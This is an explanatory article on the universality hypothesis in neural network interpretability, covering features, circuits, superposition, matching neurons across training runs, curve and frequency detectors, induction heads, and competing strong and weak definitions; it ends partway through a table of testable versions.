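# The Universality Hypothesis: Do Different Neural Networks Learn the Same Features and Circuits?

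## What does the universality hypothesis say?

An artificial neural network computes an output from an input using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over many steps until the outputs fit the training data. The universality hypothesis is the conjecture that networks trained separately mostly end up with analogous internal parts, connected in analogous ways. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) state it in *Zoom In*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Training does not guarantee this, because it leaves open how the finished network does its work, and two networks that perform equally well might work in quite different ways.

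The universality hypothesis belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out the computations inside a trained network. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists features, circuits and universality as the field's basic objects of study. Universality is a claim about features and circuits, so those two need explaining first.

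### Activations, features and circuits

A network processes its input in layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and passes it through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. For each input, a layer of 512 neurons therefore produces a list of 512 numbers. Two numbers can specify a point on a sheet of paper, and three can specify a point in a room. Likewise, 512 numbers specify a point in a 512-dimensional space, so the layer represents each photograph or sentence the network receives as a point in that space.

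A direction in the space is defined by a list of numbers, one for each neuron. How far a point lies along a direction is given by the dot product, which multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number and adds up the results. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction, so that a point far along the direction means the property is strongly present. In the simplest case, the direction involves only one neuron. For example, InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Olah and colleagues studied closely, has neurons that respond to curved boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each tuned to one orientation.

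*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews substantial evidence of features that no single direction captures, and treats "features are directions" as an approximation that holds in some settings. The word "feature" itself has no agreed definition. Most work on universality still assumes that features are directions, because directions are easy to find and measure.

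Features in one layer feed features in the next, and a circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections through which they perform a task. For example, one neuron in the middle layers of InceptionV1 detects cars, and its inputs include wheel and window features from the previous layers. Because the network handles images patch by patch, each connection has a separate weight for each position in the patch. A positive weight means that the earlier feature raises the car neuron's activation when it appears at that position, and a negative weight means that it lowers it. The weights are positive for wheels at the bottom of the patch and for windows at the top, so the neuron activates strongly when windows appear above wheels. This summary of the circuit is testable, because anyone who understands it should be able to predict what happens when the weights change.

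In language models, the nodes of a circuit are often larger components, most commonly attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. Rai and colleagues count diagrams with these larger nodes as circuits too.

### Neurons with several meanings

Comparing two networks would be fairly easy if every feature had its own neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons also make circuits hard to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations.

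The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. There is a hint of this in InceptionV1. One layer after the clean car detector, the car feature is spread over a number of neurons that mostly respond to dogs.

For example, suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three features: wheels, fur and lettering. The two activations are the coordinates of a point in a plane. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, so one solution is to drop the third feature. Another is to represent the features as three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. The projection of any arrow onto another is then the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −1/2.

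- If the input contains only wheels, the wheel reading is 1 and the other two are −1/2. A function that sets negative values to zero removes the errors, and the recovery is perfect.
- If wheels and fur occur together, each reads 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Both are detectable, at half strength.
- If all three occur together, the arrows cancel, the point sits at the centre and the information is gone.

So the triangle helps only when the features seldom coincide. If each feature appears independently in one input out of a hundred, a given pair coincides in one input out of ten thousand, and the occasional error does less harm than dropping a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data and found this trade-off. When the features were always present, the networks kept the most important ones, one per dimension, and ignored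 the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks packed in more of them, first as pairs of opposite arrows and then in shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. They also calculated each feature's share of a dimension, which is the squared length of its arrow divided by the sum of the squared readings of all the arrows along it. For the triangle this gives 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, so the three features together fill the two dimensions exactly.

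The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety: A Review*, therefore suggest that real networks may be compressed versions of much larger ones in which every feature would have its own neuron. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove it, because Bricken and colleagues still found them in networks trained so that only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition.

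The standard tool for pulling overlapping features apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It is a second, smaller network, trained on the activations of the first, that rewrites each activation list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

activations ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here each d is a direction in the dictionary and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the f's, and the second penalty pushes most of the f's to zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation samples from a layer of 512 neurons. They studied in detail a dictionary of 4,096 features, most of which were easier to interpret than the neurons. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, which in this work ranged from 512 to 131,072 entries, and a larger dictionary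 tends to split a feature into finer ones.

Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights often share fewer than half of their features. Frequent, clear-cut features tend to recur, while rare ones vary. So if the SAE dictionaries of two networks differ, some of the difference may come from the SAEs rather than the networks.

### Matching one network to another

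The simplest test of the hypothesis is to train the same network twice and change only the seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. The seed changed the starting weights and how the texts were shuffled into batches, while the code, training settings and collection of texts stayed the same. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy, except in two runs, but their individual answers to multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

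Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that two models with similar outputs may have dissimilar activations. Finding out whether two networks are alike inside therefore requires comparing their internal parts. The obvious method, comparing neuron 12 in one network with neuron 12 in the other, fails.

It fails because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. If you swap neurons 12 and 40 in one layer of a trained network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, every neuron in the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order, so the network's output is the same for every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues this and other changes to the weights that leave a network's behaviour the same. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! possible orderings, a number with 1,167 digits,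 and training doesn't favour any of them. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves that training from reordered starting weights produces the same network, reordered, which makes every ordering equally probable. Even if two runs produced the same 512 neurons, neuron 12 in the first would have one chance in 512 of corresponding to neuron 12 in the second.

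Every comparison therefore needs a matching rule. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) ran the same images through two networks and computed the correlation between the activations of each neuron in the first and each neuron in the same layer of the second. One of their matching methods paired each neuron in the first network with its most highly correlated neuron in the second, allowing several neurons to share a partner. The other gave every neuron its own partner, using the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation.

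The choice of pairing method affects whether a feature appears to be shared. Suppose that one network uses six neurons to cover the varieties of human faces and another uses five. With best-match pairing, all six have good matches. One-to-one pairing leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron, so it looks like a feature that only one network has learned. Correlation can also make different features look the same. Olah and colleagues note that a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies will activate together on most photographs.

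Matching by direction has a similar problem. In some parts of a network, no operation acts on neurons individually, so one can rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically. This is true of the main channel that carries information between a language model's layers. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that features are universal only up to such a rotation, meaning that two networks trained from different seeds have learned the same features if some rotation lines up their directions. However, a looser matching rule will produce more agreement. Klabunde and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the rule accepts any reversible linear transformation of the neurons. Under this rule, almost any two layers count as identical when they have more neurons than there are test inputs.

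A similarity measure scores how alike two networks' activations are on the same inputs, without pairing individual neurons. A common kind compares which inputs lie close together in each network. For example, researchers might run a thousand photographs through both networks and, for each network, make a table of the dot products between every pair of photographs' activation lists. The tables resemble each other if two spaniels score high in both and a spaniel and a truck score low in both. Reordering or rotating a layer doesn't change the tables, because the dot products stay the same. Centered kernel alignment, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing networks, removes the averages from both tables, treats each table as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The score runs from 0 to 1, and *Representation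 Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) ranks the method among the most widely used of its kind. Because the score describes a whole layer, it can be high even if one network has a particular feature that the other lacks.

### What the hypothesis covers

More precisely, the hypothesis is that, under some stated matching rule, separately trained networks contain features that respond to the same properties of the input, and these corresponding features have corresponding connections. Papers differ on how dissimilar the networks can be. Olah and colleagues stated the hypothesis for different models and different tasks. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) restricts it to similar tasks, and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) restricts it to similar networks trained on similar data. The easiest case is two training runs that differ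 only in random seed. Failure in this case would be strong evidence against the broader claims, but success would not settle them.

Versions of the hypothesis can also differ in whether they concern features or circuits. A claim about features might be that both networks have a direction for cars, while a claim about circuits might be that both build the car feature from wheels and windows. Shared features do not guarantee shared circuits, since one network could build its car feature from headlights and number plates instead. But a shared circuit of the kind Olah and colleagues describe does require shared features, because it connects features.

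The hypothesis may also concern algorithms, the procedures that networks carry out, described without reference to particular neurons or features. InceptionV1 recognises dogs' heads by handling left-facing and right-facing heads in separate pathways and then merging the two. Another network might separate close-up heads from distant ones and merge those. The two networks would have different features and circuits but, described abstractly enough, the same algorithm of splitting into cases and then combining them. It is hard to say how abstract the description can become before the agreement is trivial, and there is no standard answer. As *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out, researchers have mostly treated universality as a single yes-or-no question, although its parts can have different answers. The usual division into strong and weak versions is one attempt to separate these parts.

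When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, a much-studied early language model, they typically do not know whether it exists in the next larger model or in the same model trained from another seed, according to *Position* (2026). If the universality hypothesis holds, findings from small, convenient networks also apply to large ones. Otherwise, researchers need to study each new model separately.

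## Where did the claim come from?

Before anyone proposed a general hypothesis, vision researchers agreed that networks trained on natural photographs learn similar features in their first layer. Some first-layer neurons come to respond to blobs of colour, and many others become Gabor filters, which respond to edges at one particular angle. The weights of a Gabor filter form alternating positive and negative bands, so the weighted sum is large when a boundary between light and dark lines up with the bands. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, noted that these features appear across many datasets and tasks. They added that features must stop being general at some later layer, because the last layer is specific to the network's own task. How far up the network features stay general was an open question.

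### Four networks from four seeds

A year later Li and colleagues, again including Yosinski, tried to measure it. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) describes theirs as probably the first study to ask directly whether separately trained networks learn the same representations. They trained four networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by object. All four had nearly the same design as AlexNet, an influential 2012 network with five convolutional layers, which process the image patch by patch, and three further layers. The networks differed only in their random seed, and their accuracies were between 58.65% and 58.84%.

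With best-match pairing, the share of neurons with a partner above a correlation of 0.5 fell steeply with depth:

| Convolutional layer | Neurons | Share with a match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 83% |
| 2 | 256 | 63% |
| 3 | 384 | 37% |
| 4 | 384 | 8% |
| 5 | 256 | 25% |

A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient threshold, since one neuron's activation then accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other's. Even in the first layer, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 for the best-matched neurons to about 0.3 for the worst. Using a different measure changed the result little. Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much one neuron's activation reveals about the other's and, unlike correlation, is not limited to straight-line relationships. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

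A neuron with no single match in the other network might still have a counterpart spread over several neurons. Li and colleagues therefore also predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of the neurons in the same layer of the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 neurons gave a fairly good prediction, and in the second, an average of 2.5 did almost as well as all 256. The method failed in the fourth and fifth layers, where the prediction error never fell below 0.42 and was only slightly higher, about 0.48, under the strongest penalty. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks really differed there or the fitting procedure had found a poor solution.

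Their last method grouped neurons from both networks into clusters that tended to activate together. One cluster, for green objects, had four neurons from one network and three from the other. This fits their overall view that small groups of neurons represent the same information in both networks but divide it differently among individual neurons, much as two maps of the same area might use different axes, one north and east, the other north-east and south-east. Shared features also varied in strength. A second-layer neuron for horizontal lines had an average activation of 122 in one network, while similar neurons in two of the others averaged about 27.

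A follow-up by Wang, Hu and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018), had more discouraging results. They looked for the largest pair of neuron groups, one from each network, in which weighted sums of either group could reproduce every neuron in the other to within a set error. Their similarity score was the share of the layer's neurons that belonged to this pair. In most convolutional layers of two newer designs, VGG and ResNet, the score was very low, and in the deeper networks it was almost zero. Layers near the input and output sometimes scored higher, but Wang and colleagues attributed this to the networks receiving the same images and having to give the same answers. They left open whether the networks were really so different or the measure was bad. The measure is certainly strict, because each neuron that misses the cut-off is removed, which can make other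 neurons impossible to reproduce. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reviews larger recent studies in which neuron-level matching scores were meaningfully above chance.

### Three claims modelled on cell theory

On 10 March 2020 the online journal Distill published *Zoom In*, by Chris Olah and five colleagues at OpenAI. It opened the "Circuits thread", a series of short articles that mostly analyzed a single network, InceptionV1. The essay compares this work to early microscopy, and its three claims are modeled on three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann held that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that it is both a distinct entity and a building block, and that new cells form much as crystals do. Biologists kept the first two claims, but the third claim was badly wrong.

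Olah and colleagues chose this model on purpose, because they thought it useful to state a strong version of a belief even if it might prove false, as Schwann's claim about crystals did. Their first claim is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. Their second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously and understand. Their third is universality, for which they had the least evidence. They didn't present it as new, and cited Li and colleagues among others.

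The essay's argument for the third claim starts from the Gabor filters. If everyone accepts that the first layer learns the same features each time, and if later layers also contain meaningful features, it would not be very surprising for those to recur too. If the same features recur in neighbouring layers, they would naturally connect in the same ways. This makes the claim plausible, but it assumes that later layers behave like the first one, and in the AlexNet experiment only 8% of fourth-layer neurons had even a loose match. The essay does not cite Wang and colleagues, whose result is the hardest of the earlier ones to reconcile with the claim.

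### Curve detectors

The direct evidence came from two families of neurons. One family, curve detectors, was a convenient test case because it falls between the edge filters that everybody accepted and the ear or face detectors that many researchers doubted. An early layer of InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors, each tuned to a different orientation.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) set out to show in *Curve Detectors* that these neurons detect curves. When they adjusted the pixels of random noise to maximise a neuron's activation, they always got a picture of a curve. This is causal evidence, because every change to the noise was made to raise the activation. When they rotated a photograph that strongly activated one detector, that detector's activation fell and the activation of the next detector in the family rose. Simple drawings of curves could raise a neuron's activation to 24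 standard deviations above its average, and colour and brightness made little difference.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, according to whether they contained a suitable curve. When the neuron he studied activated strongly, the image very reliably contained a curve. Weak activations were much more common and less consistently linked to curves, so clear and imperfect curves together accounted for only 55% of the neuron's total activation. The researchers attributed the rest to noisy images and labeling mistakes, as some of the "unrelated" images turned out to contain faint curves that he had missed.

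The weights show how the detectors work. A curve detector gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, each connected to it by a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each position. If the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights trace out the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them, so the later detector is most active when short curved pieces lie along a longer arc. If they have opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve bending the wrong way lowers the activation. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation from one detector in the family to the next.

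Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, then used this account to build curve detectors by setting the weights by hand. Their artificial neurons responded much like the ones the network had learned, across a range of radii and orientations. This is a demanding check, because misreading the weights would probably have produced neurons that respond to something else.

### High-low frequency detectors

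*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes the other family, which few people would have predicted. These fifteen neurons in InceptionV1 respond to high frequency on one side and low frequency on the other, again with different neurons for different orientations. Frequency here means how quickly brightness changes across an image, so fine texture has high frequency and a smooth or blurred area has low frequency. For example, a hummingbird's feathers against an out-of-focus background activate these neurons. They help the network find object boundaries. Of the twenty neurons in the next layer with the strongest connections to them, eight take part in some form of boundary detection.

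A network could build such a neuron in at least two ways. The neuron's inputs might already be sensitive to orientation, or they might be plain texture detectors that the weights arrange on opposite sides of the patch. The weights are evidence for the second explanation. For every neuron in the family, the strongest connections come from the same two clusters of earlier neurons. To check this, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights as the sum of a few simple patterns. They set the number of patterns to two, and each consisted of a group of earlier neurons and a map of where that group raises or lowers the later neuron's activation.

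They then tested the two groups on artificial textures. One group responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, and the texture's angle hardly affected either. The two maps were nearly opposite, with the low-frequency group lowering the activation wherever the high-frequency group raises it. So the circuit subtracts one texture signal from the other on each side of the patch, and the orientation comes entirely from the layout of the weights.

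### The same detectors in other networks

Olah and colleagues showed examples of both families from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. These networks differ a good deal. AlexNet, for example, has eight layers, while ResNetV2-50 has about fifty. The group also reported seeing a couple of low-level features in InceptionV3, in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch, and in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs labelled by type of scene rather than by object.

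The later article on high-low frequency detectors shows individual neurons of this kind in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network, as in InceptionV1. In each network, the detectors together cover the full circle of orientations. The researchers also repeated the factorisation in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and each time they found one high-frequency and one low-frequency group with nearly opposite maps. The same two groups appeared in networks without the narrow intermediate step that InceptionV1 has in these connections, which addressed a worry that this step had made the weights look as if they had two neat parts.

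*Curve Detectors* reports that in many models, including ones trained on Places365, curve detectors respond slightly more when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. This is the most interesting cross-network evidence on curves because it is harder to predict than curve detection itself, which might be expected of any network that has to recognise objects. The shared cause may be the photographs, since many curved objects have such lines, for example wheels with spokes and clock faces. It may also be how networks of this type learn, if the preference is a side effect of an easy way to build a curve detector.

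All this evidence has weaknesses. The researchers picked out neurons that resembled the ones they already knew from InceptionV1, which makes selection effects likely, and they did not say how many networks they had examined. Every network was convolutional, and most were trained on ImageNet. The evidence from different training data was limited, since the high-low frequency article offers only three "candidate" neurons from an AlexNet trained on scenes. Cammarata and his co-authors had planned a third article comparing curve detectors across models, but it never appeared in the thread.

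*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 and found curve detectors that the study of single neurons had missed. A feature that seems absent from a second network may likewise be present without having its own neuron.

### What would count as proof

Olah and colleagues called their own evidence for universality "anecdotal". They suspected the hypothesis was true, but said they had not yet compared networks enough to be confident, and that low-level vision features might be unusual in recurring across networks.

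They were not satisfied with the earlier correlation studies either, because a fur detector can be mistaken for a dog-body detector. This is a serious problem with ImageNet, where around a hundred of the categories are dog breeds. Suppose one network has a dog-body detector whose best match in another network has a correlation of 0.8. The match could be another dog-body detector with some noise, or it could be a fur detector that usually responds to the same images. The two would respond differently to pictures of bears and fur coats, but those pictures make up a small part of the test set and barely affect the correlation.

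So the researchers proposed a higher standard of evidence. Researchers should first characterise several features carefully, then show that those same features, and not merely correlated ones, form in many models. To establish that circuits are universal too, they should find analogous features across several layers of multiple models and show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. The researchers had expected to spend a week testing curve detectors but spent months, which indicates how much work the first step involves.

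The high-low frequency detectors come closest to meeting the standard because the comparison covers weights as well as activations. But in the other networks it follows the circuit back only one layer, while the standard requires several, and the detailed tests with artificial images all used InceptionV1. The thread included no comparison of this kind for high-level features such as dogs' heads.

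Olah and colleagues said they would be even more impressed if researchers found an unfamiliar feature in an artificial network and then discovered it in an animal's brain. They considered this "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

### A periodic table, or a few important models

Much of the essay's influence comes from its argument about why the third claim, universality, matters. Circuits research only makes sense if the first two claims are true. It can make sense without universality, but whether universality holds determines what kind of research is worthwhile. Olah and colleagues asked readers to imagine that every species had cells with completely different internal parts. Biologists would then have little reason to study cells in general, and might stick to a few species that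 people care about. Similarly, if the anatomy of each species were unrelated to that of others, anatomists might study only humans and a couple of domestic animals.

If universality holds in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features", describing each feature once and then looking for it in new networks. If universality is mostly false, they would have to study a few socially important models separately and hope that companies stop replacing them every year. That hope looks less realistic now than in 2020, when it was still reasonable to study InceptionV1, which was about six years old.

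The essay also allows for intermediate cases, where some lessons carry over between models and others have to be learned again for each one. Motifs, which are abstract patterns that recur in many circuits, might carry over. One example is the split-and-merge treatment of dogs' heads in InceptionV1. The authors thought motifs might matter more than individual circuits in the long run, which suggests that the programme could survive even if the table of features is never completed.

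Researchers still rely on this argument. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) quotes the periodic-table passage to answer the objection that interpretability need only describe individual cases, not look for general laws. Barez and colleagues extend the argument from findings to tools, saying that methods developed on one model are also more likely to work on others if the strong form of universality holds.

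### From vision to language

Nearly everything in the Circuits thread concerned images. In 2022 Olsson, Elhage and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They traced the idea from Li and colleagues through the thread and repeated the periodic-table argument. Olah, who had moved to Anthropic, was the corresponding author.

They also noticed that people who studied language models already assumed a form of universality. For instance, it seemed widely accepted that many models contain attention heads that attend to the previous word. But this claim describes where a head gets its information, and two heads could attend to the same words and then do different things with them. The similarity is therefore looser than that between two curve detectors that respond to the same curves.

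Olsson and colleagues studied 34 language models, focusing on induction heads. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the probability of whatever followed it. One set of a head's weights determines which words it attends to, and another determines what it passes on. By analysing both, the researchers could argue that induction heads share a circuit as well as a pattern of attention, and could describe the feature they compute. This analysis was practical mainly in small models. In larger ones, the researchers identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random words, which gave stronger evidence that the heads recur than that they work in the same way.

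## What are the strong and weak versions, and what would refute each?

Whether the recurrence of induction heads supports the universality hypothesis depends on what the hypothesis claims. Researchers usually distinguish a strong version from a weak one, though their definitions vary.

### Three pairs of definitions

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) defines strong universality as the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that underlying principles exist, but each model implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. The paper's experiments on small networks trained to perform mathematical group operations supported the weak version and counted against the strong one.

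Bereska and Gavves keep this division but loosen the strong version, requiring only the "core" features and circuits to recur in models with similar tasks, data and training techniques. In their weak version, models generally converge on analogous solutions, but the details vary with the random seed, training settings and architecture.

Suppose two training runs differ only in seed and share 90 of their 100 features. Strong universality is then false as Chughtai and colleagues define it. It may still be true under Bereska and Gavves's definition, which requires only core features to match, if the ten unmatched features are not core. But their definition does not include a way to tell which features are core.

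Barez and colleagues define weak universality as models converging on the same algorithms or computational patterns, even if they encode them differently, and strong universality as the representations themselves converging on a shared form. Their definitions concern the level at which networks agree, whereas the other two pairs concern how much of a network is arbitrary. Two networks with identical features but different connections would fail the strong test of Chughtai and colleagues and could pass that of Barez and colleagues.

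Before applying the labels "strong" and "weak", it is clearer to ask what networks share, how exact the match is, and what range of networks it covers.

### Features, circuits or algorithms

According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), researchers often don't say what they mean by "similar", and they rarely distinguish similar features from similar circuits or algorithms. Two small constructed examples show that networks can be similar in one of these ways but not in another.

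Imagine two networks that must recognise photographs containing a cat or a dog but not both. Each has the same four features, which are 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent. The networks differ only in the weights from these features to the output neuron:

| | Cat | Dog | Both animals | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Network B | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

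For a photograph of a cat alone, network A computes 1 − 0 = 1 and network B computes 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If both animals appear, A computes 1 − 1 = 0 and B computes 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The networks' outputs and features match on every photograph, so any similarity measure that uses only activations gives a perfect score. But their circuits differ. If the "at least one" feature is forced to zero, A outputs 0 instead of 1 for a lone cat, while B's output doesn't change. To find the difference, a researcher has to look at the weights or intervene on the features.

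Suppose two networks recognise the handwritten digits 0 to 5. Network C has features for whether the digit is even or odd, and for whether it belongs to the pair 0–1, 2–3 or 4–5. Network D has features for whether the digit is below 3, and for its remainder after division by 3. Both networks determine one property with two possible values and one with three, give each digit a point for each property that fits, and choose the digit with two points. They therefore use the same algorithm, although they share no features. A lenient matching rule would wrongly treat D's "below 3" and C's "0 or 1" as the same feature, because their correlation is 0.71 and the threshold used in the 2015 AlexNet comparison was 0.5.

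How similar two algorithms are depends on how much detail the description includes. McCracken and colleagues give the example of breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of linked points by visiting nearer points first. Two programmers can store the list of points to visit in different ways and produce quite different machine code, but both have written breadth-first search. Similarity also depends on what is being described. Earlier work on small arithmetic networks used "algorithm" for what a single circuit does, while McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network. Two networks can therefore have different algorithms under one definition and the same algorithm under the other.

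McCracken and colleagues mention the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and how it physically carries out that procedure. Two networks that have learned the same task solve the same problem by construction, so a description that only restates the problem will fit both, and that agreement is no evidence for universality.

### How exact the match has to be

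Under the strictest standard, different networks must have identical features once their neurons are reordered to match. A looser standard also allows a rotation of the activation space. Still looser versions require only that every network draws its features from one family, or that networks share a core set of features and differ in the rest.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* argues for the standard that allows a rotation. Part of its evidence comes from nine seeds of a language model with 70 million weights. An SAE trained on one seed's activations failed on the others, and in the later layers its reconstructions were worse than guessing the average activation every time.

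The remedy was to run the same texts through two networks trained from different random seeds, record their activations in matrices A₁ and A₂, and find the rotation R that minimizes ‖A₂R − A₁‖. After this rotation, the original SAE accounted for 85% to 99% of the variation in the second network's activations.

This is weaker evidence of shared features than it looks. In a companion experiment on tiny networks that check brackets, the SAE accounted for about 98% to 99% of the variation after rotation. But it also accounted for 94% to 98% of the variation in random noise with the same averages and covariances as the activations. So the SAE can score well on data that contains none of the network's features.

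A more informative test is whether each SAE feature activates on the same words in both networks. In the 70-million-weight models, rotation raised the average correlation from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44, depending on the layer, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

Even before rotation, the SAE directions from different seeds matched closely in the middle layers, with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. This is puzzling because the paper also finds that the rotation between two seeds looks completely random. After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match for a direction among 4,096 others should have a cosine of only about 0.16. The high scores may therefore come from the SAE training procedure rather than from the language models.

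The results for circuits were negative. Even under the best alignment, the weights of the bracket networks differed by hundreds of times more than the paper's limit. The effects of removing components also correlated only moderately between networks, at 0.52 to 0.69, where the paper required 0.99. On this evidence, some features may be universal up to rotation, but the connections between them are not.

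### Over what range

A claim about "all models trained in similar ways" needs to specify which models it covers. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* describes each trained model by its architecture, starting weights and training data, and points out that nobody knows what a representative sample of such models would be. Someone who finds a circuit in three models therefore cannot easily say which population those models represent.

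Reports of similar representations differ widely in the range of systems they compare. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list comparisons across random seeds, layer widths, architectures, photograph datasets and training objectives, and between image and text networks. They also list comparisons with living brains, where the extent of the match is controversial. They warn that the apparent convergence depends heavily on the chosen similarity measure, so a claim that representations are similar across a given range must also specify the measure.

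Simon and colleagues pose the open problem of how widely representations converge, and ask what the "representation universality classes" are. The term comes from physics, where systems with different microscopic details can behave alike on a large scale. Here it would mean a set of training conditions that all lead to similar representations. Identifying these classes would be more useful than a verdict on universality in general, because researchers would know which other models a finding applies to. Changing one condition at a time also helps identify the source of agreement. If two architectures agree after training on the same photographs, the photographs may be the cause, and researchers can check this only by comparing models trained on different photographs.

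A universality claim combines one of three things that networks might share, one of four standards of exactness, and one of five ranges (seeds, architectures, training data, kinds of data, and brains). These choices alone give 60 possible claims, and "strong" and "weak" each cover many of them.

### Separate answers on separate axes

Two recent papers suggest abandoning a single verdict on universality. *What, Where, and How* compares two coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs. For each construct, such as a loop, the method finds the neurons that are active on every prompt containing it. It then excludes those that are also active when the keyword appears only in a comment, quoted text or a variable name. The share of neurons that remains measures how much of the model's response is specific to the construct.

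The same constructs tended to have the most specific neurons in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But for both programming languages, the most specific responses came around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. The response also built up differently across layers. For six simple Python keywords, the number of active neurons jumped at layers 2 and 3 in Qwen, but in DeepSeek it stayed close to zero until layers 10 to 12 and then climbed steadily.

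The correlation does not show that the two models share a circuit, because models can devote a similar fraction of their neurons to loops and still detect loops in different ways. Comparing only two models also can't show whether architecture, data or chance caused the differences. The study's prediction for a third model is that, if its most specific responses come early, its circuits should also build up smoothly and it should share more neurons between programming languages.

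*Toward a Theory of Generalizability* separates five ways in which parts of two models might correspond:

- They do the same job.
- They appear at the same point in training.
- They sit at a similar depth.
- They have the same relations to other parts.
- They occupy a similar region in the space of weights or activations.

The paper tests two of these, timing and depth, for attention heads that attend to the previous word, using language models of four sizes with nine seeds per size. In all four sizes, such heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, and a single curve accounted for 95% of the variation in their strength over training. Their depth varied considerably more. The results therefore support the universality of these heads well for timing but less well for depth. The study measured only where the heads attend, so whether they do the same job remains open.

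### Predictions and refutations

The table states six versions precisely enough to test once the range of each is fixed. The last column gives the null baseline, the score to expect if the claimed kind of agreement is absent.

| Version | What it predicts | What would confirm it | What would refute it | Baseline the test needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (Chughtai and colleagues) | Similarly trained models have the same features and connections, apart from the order of the neurons | Nearly every feature has a counterpart with matching weights, and removing either has the same effect | Carefully characterised features or connections that one model has and another lacks | Matches between untrained networks of the same design |
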